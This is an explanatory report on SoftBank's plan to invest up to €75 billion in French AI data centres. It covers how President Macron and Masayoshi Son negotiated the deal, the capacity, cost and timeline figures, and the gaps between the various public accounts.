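# SoftBank's plan to invest up to €75 billion in French AI data centres

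## SoftBank, France and the market for AI data centres before April 2026

On 30 May 2026 the Japanese group SoftBank announced a plan to spend up to €75 billion developing and operating 5 gigawatts of AI data centres in France. In the first phase, SoftBank would invest €45 billion to build 3.1 gigawatts by 2031 at three sites in Hauts-de-France, the country's northernmost region. President Emmanuel Macron had asked SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, for a project of this kind during a state visit to Japan two months earlier. If SoftBank builds all of it, the plan alone will raise France's data-centre capacity to more than four times its level at the end of 2025.

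### Gigawatts, buildings and chips

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. Most of the other equipment supplies the chips with electricity or removes their heat. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* describes a campus planned for Fouju, a village of 650 people between Paris and Fontainebleau. It would have 11 buildings, each 20 metres high, with 613 backup generators and 680 cooling systems. The regional environment authority puts its power consumption at around 850 megawatts.

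The industry uses that last number to measure size. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one nuclear reactor, and a site that drew one gigawatt continuously for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Floor area is a poor guide because the power that a single cabinet of servers needs has changed so much. Olivier Blum, chief executive of the French electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric, described it as going from a few kilowatts to 100 or more, in Electronic Specifier's *Schneider Electric CEO Olivier Blum calls for 'all-electric, all-digital' future*. At 100 kilowatts a cabinet, one gigawatt would power 10,000 cabinets, before any allowance for cooling. Developers also cannot quickly enlarge the power supply. Owners can swap old chips for new ones, but the grid connection limits how many they can switch on. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, however,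 so two one-gigawatt sites can differ a good deal in how much they compute.

Investment figures are harder to compare than power capacity, because some developers pay only for the building and its electrical equipment, while others also buy the chips. Two projects in the 2026 press kit of Business France (2026), the government agency that seeks to attract foreign investors, differ widely in spending per gigawatt. The data-centre operator Verne and the French investor Ardian plan to spend up to €5 billion on 500 MW near Paris, or up to €10 billion per gigawatt. Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI computing, plans to spend over €8 billion on 240 MW at Béthune, or more than €33 billion per gigawatt. Business France doesn't break down either figure, but construction and electrical equipment alone are unlikely to explain a threefold difference. Nebius needs chips because it will run a cloud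 service on its site, whereas Verne's sum probably covers little beyond buildings, power and cooling. The think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025) estimates €250–300 billion for 20 GW, or €12.5–15 billion per gigawatt, which is much closer to Verne's rate than to Nebius's.

Several kinds of company build or use AI data centres. The biggest customers and builders are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run cloud computing on a very large scale. "Neoclouds" such as Nebius and the London-founded Fluidstack are younger and specialise in renting out AI chips. Developers such as Data4, which the Canadian investor Brookfield owns, build data centres for other companies. SoftBank is not a hyperscaler and does not make a leading AI model, as Blackman points out in *AI landlord*.

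### SoftBank and Masayoshi Son

SoftBank Group is an investment holding company, meaning that it mainly owns stakes in other companies. Son, its founder and chief executive, was 68 when he announced the French plan. In recent years he has turned the group heavily towards AI. By June 2026 it had invested more than $30 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for an 11% stake, and had agreed to invest another $30 billion during the year, according to GDN Online's *France attracts $108bn foreign investment*.

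SoftBank has also invested in the buildings and power plants that AI models depend on, chiefly through Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre programme whose financing it leads. It turned to Europe later. Son told the French weekly La Tribune Dimanche that the group had so far invested mainly in the United States, Japan and the rest of Asia, Daily Sabah reported.

### French capacity and French electricity

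France had roughly 1.5 GW of installed data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, according to Blum. His company sells equipment to the whole industry, so he is well placed to know, but it is also SoftBank's partner in the plan, which gives him an interest in making the project look large. The figure covers all data centres, including those that do ordinary cloud and business computing. SoftBank's first phase would be about twice that capacity, and the full 5 GW would be more than three times it.

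Paris is one of Europe's five main data-centre cities, with Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam and Dublin, but France had lagged the other large markets in recent years, according to a feature in the trade magazine DCD. This lag partly explains why the country's base was small. Groupe d'études géopolitiques argued in February 2025 that France should have at least 5–6 GW for AI alone by 2028, a tenth of American capacity, in line with the French economy's size relative to the American one. SoftBank's plan is about as large as that target, but even its first phase runs to 2031.

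France produces the largest electricity surplus in the EU, and more than 95% of its output is low-carbon, most of it from nuclear plants, according to Business France. This supply suits data centres, which run day and night and whose customers often have climate targets. In a study for the French institute Ifri, Buffard and Rochegonde (2025) write that Scandinavia and France attract data centres with cheap and abundant energy, while Germany, Britain and Ireland attract them with industry, finance or tax arrangements. The two researchers expected the largest new sites to reach five gigawatts each. Son said in the La Tribune Dimanche interview that France's production and export of energy was "absolutely crucial" to his choice.

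Data centres appeal to the French state because they would be domestic buyers for some of the electricity France exports. Those exports have been running at more than 90 TWh a year, according to Macron (2026) in *Déclaration du Président de la République en présence de Masayoshi Son*. By February 2025 the state-owned utility EDF had offered developers four sites on its own land, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*.

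France has surplus electricity overall, but a particular site may still lack a high-voltage connection. Sami Slim, who runs the French business of the Japanese data-centre operator Telehouse, said in the Financial Times' *France's €110bn AI boom tests Emmanuel Macron's tech ambitions* that a connection can take eight years. To shorten the wait, the grid operator RTE designed a fast-track procedure of three to four years for very large users, and the government had it start with five sites. Le Bosquel, near Amiens, got the largest initial allowance, 1,000 MW. The port of Dunkirk, Escaudain, Fouju and Montereau got 700 MW each.

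### Choose France and what its totals count

Macron has held the Choose France summit every year since January 2018, usually at the palace of Versailles. Heads of foreign companies meet him and his ministers, more than 400 meetings a year by the official count, and the government uses the occasion to publish a list of what the companies intend to invest. Business France gives these totals for the first eight years:

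| Year | Announcements | Amount (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 2019 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 2020 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 2021 | 22 | 3.6 |
| 2022 | 35 | 10.8 |
| 2023 | 28 | 13.0 |
| 2024 | 56 | 15.0 |
| 2025 | 53 | 40.8 |

Past summits produced 231 announcements totalling €87.7 billion. On 1 June 2026, beside Son, Macron said that these summits had brought in €87 billion of foreign investment, "confirmed, delivered" ("confirmés, délivrés"), and more than 50,000 jobs. *France gets US$108bil in investment pledges*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, repeats his claim that companies had invested €87 billion. But that figure is the sum of the announcements. Nearly half of it, €40.8 billion, was announced in 2025, much of it for multi-year construction, so companies can hardly have finished spending it by June 2026.

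No one seems to correct the old entries either. The French Foreign Ministry (2025) listed 178 announcements worth €46.9 billion for all the summits up to 2024 in its press kit a year earlier, and the 2026 kit has the same figures for those years. If any company cut, enlarged or dropped its plans between the two kits, the total did not change.

Some of the money has gone into factories. Macron had just visited a site of the German manufacturer Vorwerk near Châteaudun, which he held up as an example. There is also evidence of France's appeal to investors apart from the summit's figures. The consultancy EY, which counts projects rather than their value, recorded 852 foreign investments in France in 2025, against 730 in Britain and 548 in Germany, and has ranked France first in Europe for seven years running. Data centres, though, have been slower. Telehouse announced in 2024 that it would spend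 €1 billion to expand from four French sites to eight. Two years later it was about two years behind schedule, and it blamed administrative hurdles.

The deputy Eléonore Caroit had already raised the lack of follow-up in parliament. After the 2025 summit, she praised its record total and asked for a monitoring system to make sure the investments happened, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Sommet Choose France*. A deputy from the far-right National Rally had heckled her with "Pipeau!" (roughly "hogwash") as soon as she named the event.

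### The €109 billion of 2025

The largest AI pledges before SoftBank's were made at the AI Action Summit that Macron hosted in Paris in February 2025. In a speech published on the government site Vie publique, he announced €109 billion of French and foreign private investment and called that "confirmed" too. MGX, a fund in the United Arab Emirates, was to provide about €50 billion for the campus that its consortium now plans at Fouju. AFP's *Canada's Brookfield to pour EUR20 bn into French AI infrastructure* (2025) reported that Brookfield was to invest €20 billion by 2030. Fluidstack was to start with €10 billion for a one-gigawatt site. These three pledges made up nearly three quarters of the total.

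The government measured progress on these pledges in sites and megawatts, and there is no official figure in euros for how much investment had started by the spring of 2026. In January 2026 the French ministry for AI and digital affairs reported in *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026) that 13 developers had made pledges at the AI summit or at Choose France events, and that more than three quarters of them had secured a site or were doing so. The state had identified 63 suitable sites, and developers had secured 26 of them. Across all the projects that the ministry knew of, companies were looking for 28.6 GW, about nineteen times the country's installed capacity, and 5.8 GW had both a site and a commitment to connect it.

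According to Business France, 11 of the 13 had at least one site by June. The agency says in one chapter that developers had secured 6 GW of power and in the next that they had secured 15 GW, and does not reconcile the two figures. The lower figure is safer to use because it is close to the ministry's 5.8 GW, and the ministry explained what it was counting. A developer with a site and a grid commitment may still lack permits, customers and loans. Several people in the sector told the Financial Times that companies often announce large data centres years before securing the financing.

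The individual projects fit that description. The MGX consortium, which includes the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI company Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia, signed its connection agreement with RTE on 26 January 2026, the first under the fast-track procedure. Business France describes the consortium's Fouju campus as under construction. Four days after the kit came out, Terra Daily still described the campus as planned, and reported residents' meetings and a protest picnic at the end of May. The two accounts could both be right if the consortium had begun only preparatory work, but neither confirms this. The first phase is due in 2028. Brookfield raised its pledge to €30 billion in 2026, split between Cambrai and Escaudain, but its head of AI infrastructure did not expect the company's northern project to have power before 2029.

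Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Fluidstack had dropped its €10 billion project, as well as a second one south of Paris with Mistral and the developer Eclairion. Macron had counted the €10 billion as confirmed, but Fluidstack had signed only a memorandum of understanding with two French ministers at the summit, which usually doesn't commit anyone to build. The company was moving its resources to the United States, where it had a $50 billion agreement to build data centres for the AI company Anthropic, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026).

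The abandoned site was Le Bosquel, which had the largest fast-track connection in France. Local authorities reopened it to other bidders but had not chosen one when the news broke, about two weeks before Macron left for Tokyo.

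## How Macron and Son negotiated the plan, April to May 2026

### The request in Tokyo

Macron visited Japan from 31 March to 2 April 2026, according to the joint statement he and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi issued on 1 April (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Déclaration conjointe du Président de la République française*, 2026). During the trip he met Son and asked him for an AI data-centre project that he and Son could announce at the Choose France summit on 1 June.

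Son gave the fullest account of that conversation while standing beside Macron at the Élysée Palace on the day of the summit. The machine transcript, *FULL PRESSER* (2026), contains errors (Bouchain appears as "Dushant"), but Rose and Bridge, who covered the event for Reuters, quote the central exchange in the same words. As Son told it, Macron asked whether he could do something in France with French electricity. Son answered that if France had the power, he could build the data centres. "Masa, are you quick?" Macron asked, because the summit was only two months away, and Son said he was. When Macron asked how much he could do, Son offered to try for 2 GW and said he would need French support. Macron agreed and proposed that their teams look together for a location and "all the conditions".

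Macron gave much the same account that morning, calling the deadline a challenge he had set Son. Each man had good reason to be gracious with the other standing next to him, so their agreement on the account is only weak evidence that it is true. *SoftBank’s Son in talks for major data centre project in France*, a Bloomberg report by Lee, Antony and Berthelot published on 11 May, is better evidence because it appeared before there was an announced deal for anyone to take credit for. It cited people familiar with the talks who said that Macron had proposed the idea in Tokyo.

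The day and setting of the meeting are less certain. The Financial Times' *SoftBank pledges €75bn to build Europe’s biggest AI facility in France* cites people familiar with the meeting as saying that the two men dined together in Tokyo in early April. Il Sole 24 Ore's *SoftBank invests 75 billion in France to build Europe's largest AI hub* also reports the dinner, but credits the Financial Times, so it does not independently confirm it. The summary attached to the machine transcript dates the meeting to 1 April, apparently because the software transcribed Macron's words as "beginning of April 1st". The Élysée's text gives only "début avril" (early April).

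Macron was also busy on the evening of 1 April. He had a summit meeting with Takaichi at six o'clock, followed by a signing ceremony, a joint press announcement and a working dinner, according to *Japan-France Summit Meeting and Working Dinner (Summary)* from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. A dinner with Son on 2 April, the last day of the visit, would fit his schedule, but none of these accounts confirms it.

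The two governments did not present the project as part of their official business, and Macron's request to Son seems to have been a separate sales pitch on the same trip. Macron and Takaichi did not mention SoftBank in the joint statement's passages on economic and scientific cooperation. Their separate declaration on AI, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Déclaration conjointe franco-japonaise sur la coopération dans le domaine de l’intelligence artificielle*, mentions data-centre equipment once, in a list of technologies on which the two countries might cooperate.

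### From 2 gigawatts to 5

Son later raised his offer by phone. He said on 1 June that he and Macron had exchanged texts after Tokyo, and that he had told the president "maybe I can go for a challenge for 5 gigawatts". He did not say when this happened or who wrote first.

Son most likely volunteered the higher number, perhaps with encouragement, though the sources differ. Macron answered him in English, and in the machine transcript he tells Son "you want to go to five". The Élysée published that part of the speech in French as "nous voulions augmenter jusqu'à cinq", or "we wanted to go up to five". The English is probably closer to what Macron said, even though it was transcribed by machine, and it agrees with Son's version.

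According to Son, he had agreed in person to try for a project before Macron texted him, and the texts only made it bigger. *Macron and Modi court tech CEOs in AI infrastructure race* (Stan, 2026) gave the texts a larger role in July, reporting that Macron had texted Son to land a €75 billion deal.

Meanwhile the French and SoftBank teams were looking for land with a grid connection. By 1 June they had settled on Le Bosquel, Dunkirk and Bouchain, which together gave the plan about 3 GW. Son said that SoftBank was evaluating another 3 GW, which would be more than enough to reach 5 GW if all of it proved usable. Son had therefore promised Macron the capacity before the teams had found sites for it, and they still had not found them all when the two men announced it. This largely explains why the plan was divided into a first phase, for which the teams had sites, and an extension, for which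 they had only candidates.

Little else about April and May is public, as Macron intended. In his speech he declined to give details of further sites or of plans to build robots in France, and said he would continue, as in previous months, to announce things once they were certain.

### The $100 billion report

The plan stayed secret until 11 May, when Lee and colleagues reported that Son was considering a French project and might unveil it with Macron within weeks. Two of their sources said that Son had floated the idea of investing as much as $100 billion, but might invest far less if he gave priority to other projects. One source said that Son was used to such requests from the heads of companies, but that a direct approach from a head of state intrigued him and he began to review the matter in earnest. SoftBank declined to comment and the Élysée did not respond.

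Lee and colleagues also cautioned that the details were still changing, that Son regularly revises a long list of investment ideas, and that he had already announced hundreds of billions of dollars of AI infrastructure around the world that he had not yet built.

On 30 May SoftBank put its planned investment at up to €75 billion, or $87 billion at the exchange rate in *SoftBank plans up to €75 billion investment in French AI centers* (Berthelot, 2026). That is 13% below the amount in the earlier report. The first phase, the only part with named sites and a completion date, came to €45 billion, or roughly $52 billion.

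It is unclear whether Son shrank his plan in May or more than doubled it, because Lee and colleagues did not give a capacity for the $100 billion figure, which may not cover the same things as the announced total. Son had a possible reason to scale back, since SoftBank had recently cut the size of a loan it wanted to raise against its OpenAI shares after some creditors hesitated. At the announced rate of €15 billion per gigawatt, $100 billion would pay for between 5 and 6 GW, so the sources could have been describing the larger offer that Son made by text. However, the Financial Times gives an industry estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt including computing equipment, and SoftBank's Ohio project, announced in March at up to $500 billion for 10 GW, works out at the same rate. At that rate, $100 billion would buy the 2 GW that Son had first offered in Tokyo.

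The anonymous sources were right that Macron had started the talks in Tokyo and that Choose France was the likely occasion, and they were close on the size of the investment. That makes the remark about Son's motives more believable, although it comes from one person, and a motive is harder for an insider to know than a number.

### Son's own reasons

La Tribune Dimanche released an interview with Son on Saturday 30 May, the day of SoftBank's announcement. Son said he had made his decision after meeting Macron in April, according to the AFP report *SoftBank vows to spend $87.5 billion on AI centers in France* (Ricard and Malti, 2026). He was "very impressed", in Berthelot's translation, by how personally committed Macron was to France's economic success.

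Son gave more weight to electricity. When the paper asked why he had picked France, he answered that the country produces and exports energy, which he called "absolutely decisive" for AI infrastructure, according to *SoftBank to build up AI data centres in France with major investment* (Hummel, 2026). In the passages that news agencies quote, he compliments Macron warmly but does not say that Macron was the deciding factor.

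Both reasons could be true. France's electricity surplus made it a sensible place to build, but any developer could have noticed the surplus well before April 2026, so it does not explain why SoftBank, a latecomer to Europe, would commit to France within two months. Macron's request, which came with a date, explains that much better.

SoftBank also had business reasons to invest. Berthelot suggests that new data centres could give the group AI revenue from sources other than ChatGPT. According to the Financial Times, Son's wider data-centre plans had partly replaced the original idea for Stargate, which was to supply computing to OpenAI alone. Besides the Ohio project, SoftBank belonged to a consortium planning 5 GW in Abu Dhabi. Son was already looking for places to build at this scale, so Macron probably had more influence on where and when he built next than on whether he did.

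### How much of it Macron negotiated

Bloomberg's wording about Macron's role became firmer between May and June, while the evidence for what happened in Tokyo stayed about the same, apart from what Son and Macron said in public. On 11 May Bloomberg reported that Macron had "proposed" an idea. On 30 May it said the commitment reflected "personal diplomacy", and Berthelot repeated the story of the intrigued investor without mentioning that it came from a single anonymous source. In early June, in the report carried by The Star, Bloomberg wrote that Macron had "personally negotiated" the deal when he travelled to Japan. On 15 June *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by Energy Connects, said he had "convinced" SoftBank. Berthelot worked on at least three of the four reports, and none of the later ones cites a new witness to the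 talks.

That evidence supports much of the claim. Macron made the request himself, chose the date, and stayed in direct contact with Son while the project grew. Son credits him with all of this and has no obvious reason to understate his own initiative. Their meeting on the morning of 1 June followed the same pattern, with the two discussing more data centres and manufacturing AI robots in France, a subject Son said Macron was passionate about.

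In his first conversation with Macron, Son offered to try for 2 GW but named no site and, as far as he has said, no sum. The sites, the partners and the €75 billion all came afterwards, so Macron cannot have negotiated the deal "when he travelled to Japan". On 1 June, Macron switched to French to explain how France had secured the €45 billion in two months. He credited available nuclear electricity and the work that local authorities and RTE had done to prepare the sites for a quick connection, and did not mention his own bargaining.

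Much of that work predated the Tokyo meeting. The energy regulator had approved the fast-track connection procedure in spring 2025 (RTE, 2026), and Le Bosquel already had its fast-track allowance when Fluidstack abandoned the site. Nobody has said whether Macron had Le Bosquel in mind when he spoke to Son, but his government had reason to want another developer there. SoftBank took on the site with the French company Sesterce, in what SoftBank Group describes as a joint venture. At Bouchain, EDF owned the land and ran a call for bids.

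The ministries' role is less clear. Macron thanked his staff, his ministers, Business France and the DGE (the economy ministry's directorate for business), but he was referring to France's record in attracting investors, not to SoftBank in particular. Rollon Mouchel-Blaisot, the prefect who represents the state in the Somme, openly supported the Le Bosquel project and praised its benefits for the area in the companies' press release, which appears in StorageNewsletter's *Choose France Summit 2026* (2026).

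Bloomberg, Reuters, AFP and the Financial Times do not name any official who worked on SoftBank's project, so it is impossible to tell how the Élysée and the economy ministry divided the work. According to Energy Connects, the advisers who handled the talks call Macron's AI effort "Project Marengo", after the battle of 1800 in which Napoleon beat an Austrian army through speed and decisive action. Son seems to have heard the name, because the summary of the machine transcript has him renaming his project "Melango".

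Bloomberg reports that Macron had earlier personally negotiated the pledge from MGX, the Emirati fund behind the Fouju campus, with the president of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. MGX's consortium has since doubled its planned capacity to 3 GW, while Fluidstack, which had signed its memorandum with two ministries, left. Two cases are too few to show that investors keep promises to a president better than promises to his ministers, and MGX had not finished building anything either.

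### What France offered in return

Macron pitched plentiful nuclear power and faster approval for AI facilities at the dinner, according to the Financial Times' sources. Son has said publicly that French officials also helped find sites. None of the reporting on the talks mentions a subsidy, a tax concession or an electricity price agreed for SoftBank alone.

Macron could mainly offer a faster grid connection. A developer who applied for an ordinary high-voltage connection in 2026 might not have power until 2034, three years after the end of SoftBank's first phase. On the fast track, the same developer could have it by 2030. France could make this offer quickly because it had already created the procedure and listed sites where it could be used, along with other suitable land. Ricard and Malti count 35 sites ready for data centres, close to the number that the AI ministry listed in January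 as not yet secured by developers. If the government had started this work in April, it could not have had three sites to announce by 1 June, even with a good relationship between Macron and Son.

François Ruffin, a left-wing candidate for the presidency in 2027, objects to those general terms. In Nous Président !'s *Plan DATA CENTERS* (2026), which his campaign published in October, he argues that the state gives data centres exceptional legal status, faster connections, favourable tariffs and a lower electricity tax, and asks for nothing in exchange. He also says that the state presents local councils with a decision already made. His complaint is about the whole industry, and he offers no evidence of a special bargain with SoftBank. Still, advantages open to every large developer can be worth a great deal to one that plans to use 5 GW.

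Son accepted Macron's date and offered a much larger figure than the one he had started with. On 1 June, Macron mentioned only one signed agreement, a partnership between SoftBank and Schneider Electric that the companies had signed at the Élysée that morning. He did not mention any contract between SoftBank and the French state.

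## What SoftBank announced on 30 May and 1 June: money, capacity and dates

SoftBank published its terms on Saturday 30 May, two days before Son and Macron presented them at the Élysée. SoftBank (2026) announced a "commitment to develop and operate 5 GW of AI data center capacity in France" and an investment of up to €75 billion. The press release mostly described the first phase, and placed the Dunkirk site in Loon-Plage, a commune beside the port. Its only statement about the rest was that SoftBank "also plans to develop additional sites across France". It did not give the size of this extension, so the figures for it below subtract the first phase from the total.

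| | First phase | Extension | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | €45 billion | €30 billion | up to €75 billion |
| Capacity | 3.1 GW | 1.9 GW | 5 GW |
| Cost per gigawatt | €14.5 billion | €15.8 billion | €15 billion |
| Sites | Dunkirk, Le Bosquel, Bouchain | not named | |
| Date | by 2031 | none given | none given |

### What "up to" covers

In the release, "up to" qualifies the €75 billion but not the 5 GW. Read literally, the release commits SoftBank to 5 GW and caps the cost, so the company could build all of it for €70 billion and still meet that commitment. The €45 billion figure also appears without "up to".

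Most people who repeated the figure read it more loosely, to mean that the extension might not happen. Rose and Bridge wrote that the €45 billion "could potentially rise" to €75 billion. Macron said that the remainder "pourra arriver" (may come) in the years ahead, and later described the €75 billion as "souhaités" (hoped for). Son was the least cautious, telling La Tribune Dimanche that it would be "75 billion euros in total", according to The Jakarta Post (2026). The looser reading is safer because SoftBank had neither a place nor a date for the last 1.9 GW.

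Son said on 1 June that SoftBank would not put up all of the money itself, so the €75 billion is roughly what the projects would cost rather than what SoftBank would spend.

The release has no breakdown of what the money would buy. At the Élysée, Son said the data centres would cost €75 billion and that chips and systems would cost extra. The announced sum therefore seems to cover buildings, electrical equipment and cooling.

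The €45 billion may also cover part of the factory project at Dunkirk, where SoftBank plans to make enclosures for data-centre equipment and Schneider Electric plans to assemble power modules. Macron mentioned the two plants together with the €45 billion, and neither company gave a separate price for them. The plants would probably cost too little to change the total much.

### Why the summit counted only €45 billion

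The French government reported a record €93 billion of investment from 71 announcements at Choose France on 1 June. SoftBank's first phase made up 48% of the total. The total excludes the extension because, as Macron said in his speech, the organisers left out the SoftBank money that was still to come.

SoftBank had made the same distinction two days earlier, when it described only the first phase as part of the summit. But in a second release that day, about Le Bosquel, SoftBank Group described the whole 5 GW commitment as announced at the summit.

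The arithmetic supports Macron's account, although the summit's press kit, Choose France's *9e édition du Sommet* (2026), could mislead a reader who adds up its entries, because its SoftBank entry leads with the €75 billion. Five other investors announced up to about €35 billion of AI infrastructure: about €23 billion from Brookfield's increase and the Nebius and Verne projects, a second site that the MGX consortium put at about €7.5 billion, and up to €4 billion from Phoenix Group, an Emirati company. Adding SoftBank's €45 billion gives about €80 billion, while adding €75 billion would give almost €110 billion, which is more than the total for the whole summit.

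So AI infrastructure accounted for around 85% of the record total if the organisers counted the other plans at their maximum, which is unclear. For instance, the kit lists Phoenix Group's €4 billion as "potential" investment, which sounds no firmer than SoftBank's extension.

The organisers left out the extension, which made the headline number smaller but easier to defend. If they had included it, the total would have been €123 billion, with SoftBank responsible for 61%. The other 70 announcements came to €48 billion, which would still have set a record without SoftBank, exceeding the €40.8 billion of 2025.

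### Whether the extension depends on the first phase

According to *SoftBank in France* (2026), from the trade publication ActuIA, the extra €30 billion is "conditional on the successful execution of phase 1", and SoftBank would have to deploy 3.1 GW before it released the next tranche. If that were right, work on the extension would be unlikely to start before about 2031.

ActuIA states the condition directly after a quotation from Son's interview with La Tribune Dimanche, which makes the condition look like his. But in the quotation Son says only that the investment totals €75 billion, including €45 billion by 2031 in Hauts-de-France. The Jakarta Post has nearly the same quotation without the condition. Hummel and Berthelot, who both drew on the interview, do not mention the condition, and it does not appear in SoftBank's release, the press kit or Macron's speech.

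The two men's remarks on 1 June also suggest that SoftBank can start the second phase before it finishes the first. SoftBank was already evaluating another 3 GW of sites, and Macron said that France had identified further places to build. If the second phase had to wait for the first, SoftBank would have little reason to look for land five years early.

ActuIA's article contains other numerical errors. It says SoftBank's commitment is nearly twice the size of all the other 2026 announcements combined. Those total €48 billion, slightly more than SoftBank's €45 billion, and even €75 billion would be only about one and a half times as much. The article also calculates a percentage difference between $52 billion and €75 billion without converting the currencies.

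The condition is most likely ActuIA's own interpretation, since there is no evidence that SoftBank made it a term of the plan. It is still reasonable as a forecast, because a developer that ran late or could not find customers in Hauts-de-France would struggle to raise another €30 billion.

### Three sets of dates

SoftBank's date for the first phase is "by 2031", which could mean before that year begins or during it. Quartz (2026) took it to mean before the end of 2031. Hummel reported that SoftBank would invest the €45 billion over the next five years, which would run to mid-2031.

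Macron said that work would begin within the next few months, that the aim was to finish the three sites between late 2029 and mid-2030, and that they would be fully in production by the end of 2030. That final date matches SoftBank's "by 2031" if the company meant before the start of 2031, but is up to a year earlier if it meant during 2031.

La Tribune Dimanche published different dates again. As Hummel relayed them, Le Bosquel would come into operation in 2028 and Dunkirk in 2031. The 2028 date is compatible with Macron's timetable, because developers usually open a large campus building by building, and SoftBank could open part of Le Bosquel in 2028 and complete it a year or two later. However, according to the press kit, RTE's fast-track procedure should connect very large sites to the grid around 2028 or 2029, so a 2028 opening leaves almost no room for delay. SoftBank Group's release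 on Le Bosquel gave no opening date.

SoftBank planned a similar pace in Ohio. When it announced its project there in March 2026, it expected to complete the first 800 MW or so in early 2028, according to Insurance Journal's *SoftBank’s Son Says Ohio Data Center to Be $500 Billion Project* (2026). That is a little under two years for roughly the capacity of Le Bosquel. The Ohio schedule was also a plan, so it doesn't show that SoftBank can build this quickly.

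The Dunkirk date is harder to reconcile. A site that comes into operation in 2031 cannot be finished by mid-2030 and in full production by that December, unless the newspaper used "operation" to mean something later than Macron's full production. Hummel also reports that the two sites will provide more than 5 GW between them, which cannot be right. Le Bosquel is a 1 GW project, so Dunkirk would need more than 4 GW, but SoftBank plans only 3.1 GW for all three sites. The 5 GW figure seems to be the capacity of the whole plan, wrongly assigned to two of its sites. That error is a reason to be wary of the dates in the same report, although they may have come from Son himself.

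SoftBank's own date is the best one for judging the company's progress, because SoftBank chose it and put it in writing. Macron called his dates a target ("objectif"), and SoftBank did not adopt them in its release.

Spread evenly over five years, the first phase would cost €9 billion a year. ActuIA proposes judging progress by comparison with Stargate. Citing The Information, it reports that Stargate had turned $15 billion of an announced $100 billion into actual projects after a year, and it calculates that the same 15% would mean about €6.7 billion in France by June 2027. A plan that was exactly on schedule could easily have spent less than that by then, because builders normally spend less in the first year, on design, permits and groundworks, than they do once the expensive equipment arrives.

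### The cost of a gigawatt

The first phase works out at €14.5 billion per gigawatt and the extension at €15.8 billion, 9% more. The difference is probably not meaningful. At the first-phase rate, the extension's 1.9 GW would cost €27.6 billion and bring the total to €72.6 billion, which a company could naturally announce as "up to €75 billion".

Both rates are close to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques estimate and less than half of what Nebius, which needs chips for its cloud service, plans to spend per gigawatt. This supports Son's statement that the €75 billion does not include chips.

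At the exchange rate that Rose and Bridge used, SoftBank's French plan costs about $17.5 billion per gigawatt. That is roughly a third of the headline rate of $50 billion per gigawatt for its Ohio project, announced ten weeks earlier. SoftBank estimated that the first 800 MW in Ohio would cost $30–40 billion, or about $37–50 billion per gigawatt.

The American figure appears to include the first set of computing equipment, so construction in France is unlikely to be three times cheaper. Financial News (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, quoted Son as saying that SoftBank would first invest $500 billion "and then upgrade semiconductors and systems every five years", which implies that the initial sum covers the first semiconductors and systems.

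The two projects' gigawatt figures may not be directly comparable either. In August OpenAI agreed to lease the Ohio site for ten years, and Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gave its size as 8 GW of computing capacity supplied by 10 GW of new power generation. If the $500 billion figure still holds, that is $62.5 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity. SoftBank has not said whether its 5 GW in France means the power that reaches the computers or all the power the sites draw, including for cooling. This alone could put comparisons between the two projects off by a quarter.

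### Son's $750 billion

On 1 June Son put the data centres at €75 billion, then said that with "the chip and system" the total was "going to be close to 750 billion dollars", according to the machine transcript *President Macron and SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son Deliver Joint Statement in Paris* (2026). Quartz cites a CNBC report with the same figure, which makes a transcription error less likely.

Son's figure of $750 billion for 5 GW comes to $150 billion per gigawatt, three times the rate SoftBank had announced for Ohio, which apparently included chips. At the Ohio rate, 5 GW would cost $250 billion. Son's figure is therefore about $500 billion too high if it covers building and equipping the French sites once.

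The $750 billion figure Son gave in Paris makes more sense as a cost over 20 years. In Ohio, he had said that a further $1 trillion would follow the first $500 billion over two decades, and Jiji Press' *SoftBank’s Son Unveils AI Data Center Project in Ohio* (2026) reported the total as $1.5 trillion. For 10 GW, that is $150 billion per gigawatt, or $750 billion for half the capacity.

The component costs are also consistent with "close to 750". If a gigawatt of buildings, power and cooling costs $17.5 billion, as in the French plan, and a gigawatt with its first chips costs $50 billion, as in Ohio, then the first set of chips and systems costs $32.5 billion. If SoftBank or its customers replaced the equipment every five years, they would buy three more sets within 20 years, for $97.5 billion. The total would be $147.5 billion per gigawatt, or just under $740 billion for 5 GW. This assumes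 that construction costs the same in both countries and that a gigawatt of chips keeps its price for 20 years, neither of which is certain.

Son did not mention 20 years in Paris, though, and he may simply have misplaced a zero. The number is ten times 75, and he was switching between euros and dollars as he spoke, remarking that he had to convert. The 20-year explanation seems more likely because he used almost the same words about chips and systems in Ohio, where the longer period was explicit. This remains an inference, as SoftBank does not appear to have corrected or explained the figure since.

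On either explanation, the $750 billion is not part of what SoftBank pledged to France. The company left it out of the release, and Macron did not repeat it in his speech. The $250 billion implied by the Ohio rate is a better guide to the initial cost of 5 GW of working AI data centres. That is about €214 billion, nearly three times the announced investment, and someone would have to fund the difference before the data centres could operate.

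### "Certain and firm"

Macron said the three gigawatts in the north and the joint investment with Schneider Electric at Dunkirk were "du sûr et du ferme" (certain and firm). He several times called €45 billion of the plan "confirmés" (confirmed), and said France hoped for the other €30 billion.

SoftBank's language was weaker. It did use the word "commitment", and Roland Lescure, the French economy minister, wrote in the same release of SoftBank's "decision to invest massively". But SoftBank wrote that the first phase "includes plans to deliver" 3.1 GW, and it used the same verb for the extension, which Macron had described only as a hope. It never called the €45 billion firm or confirmed in the release.

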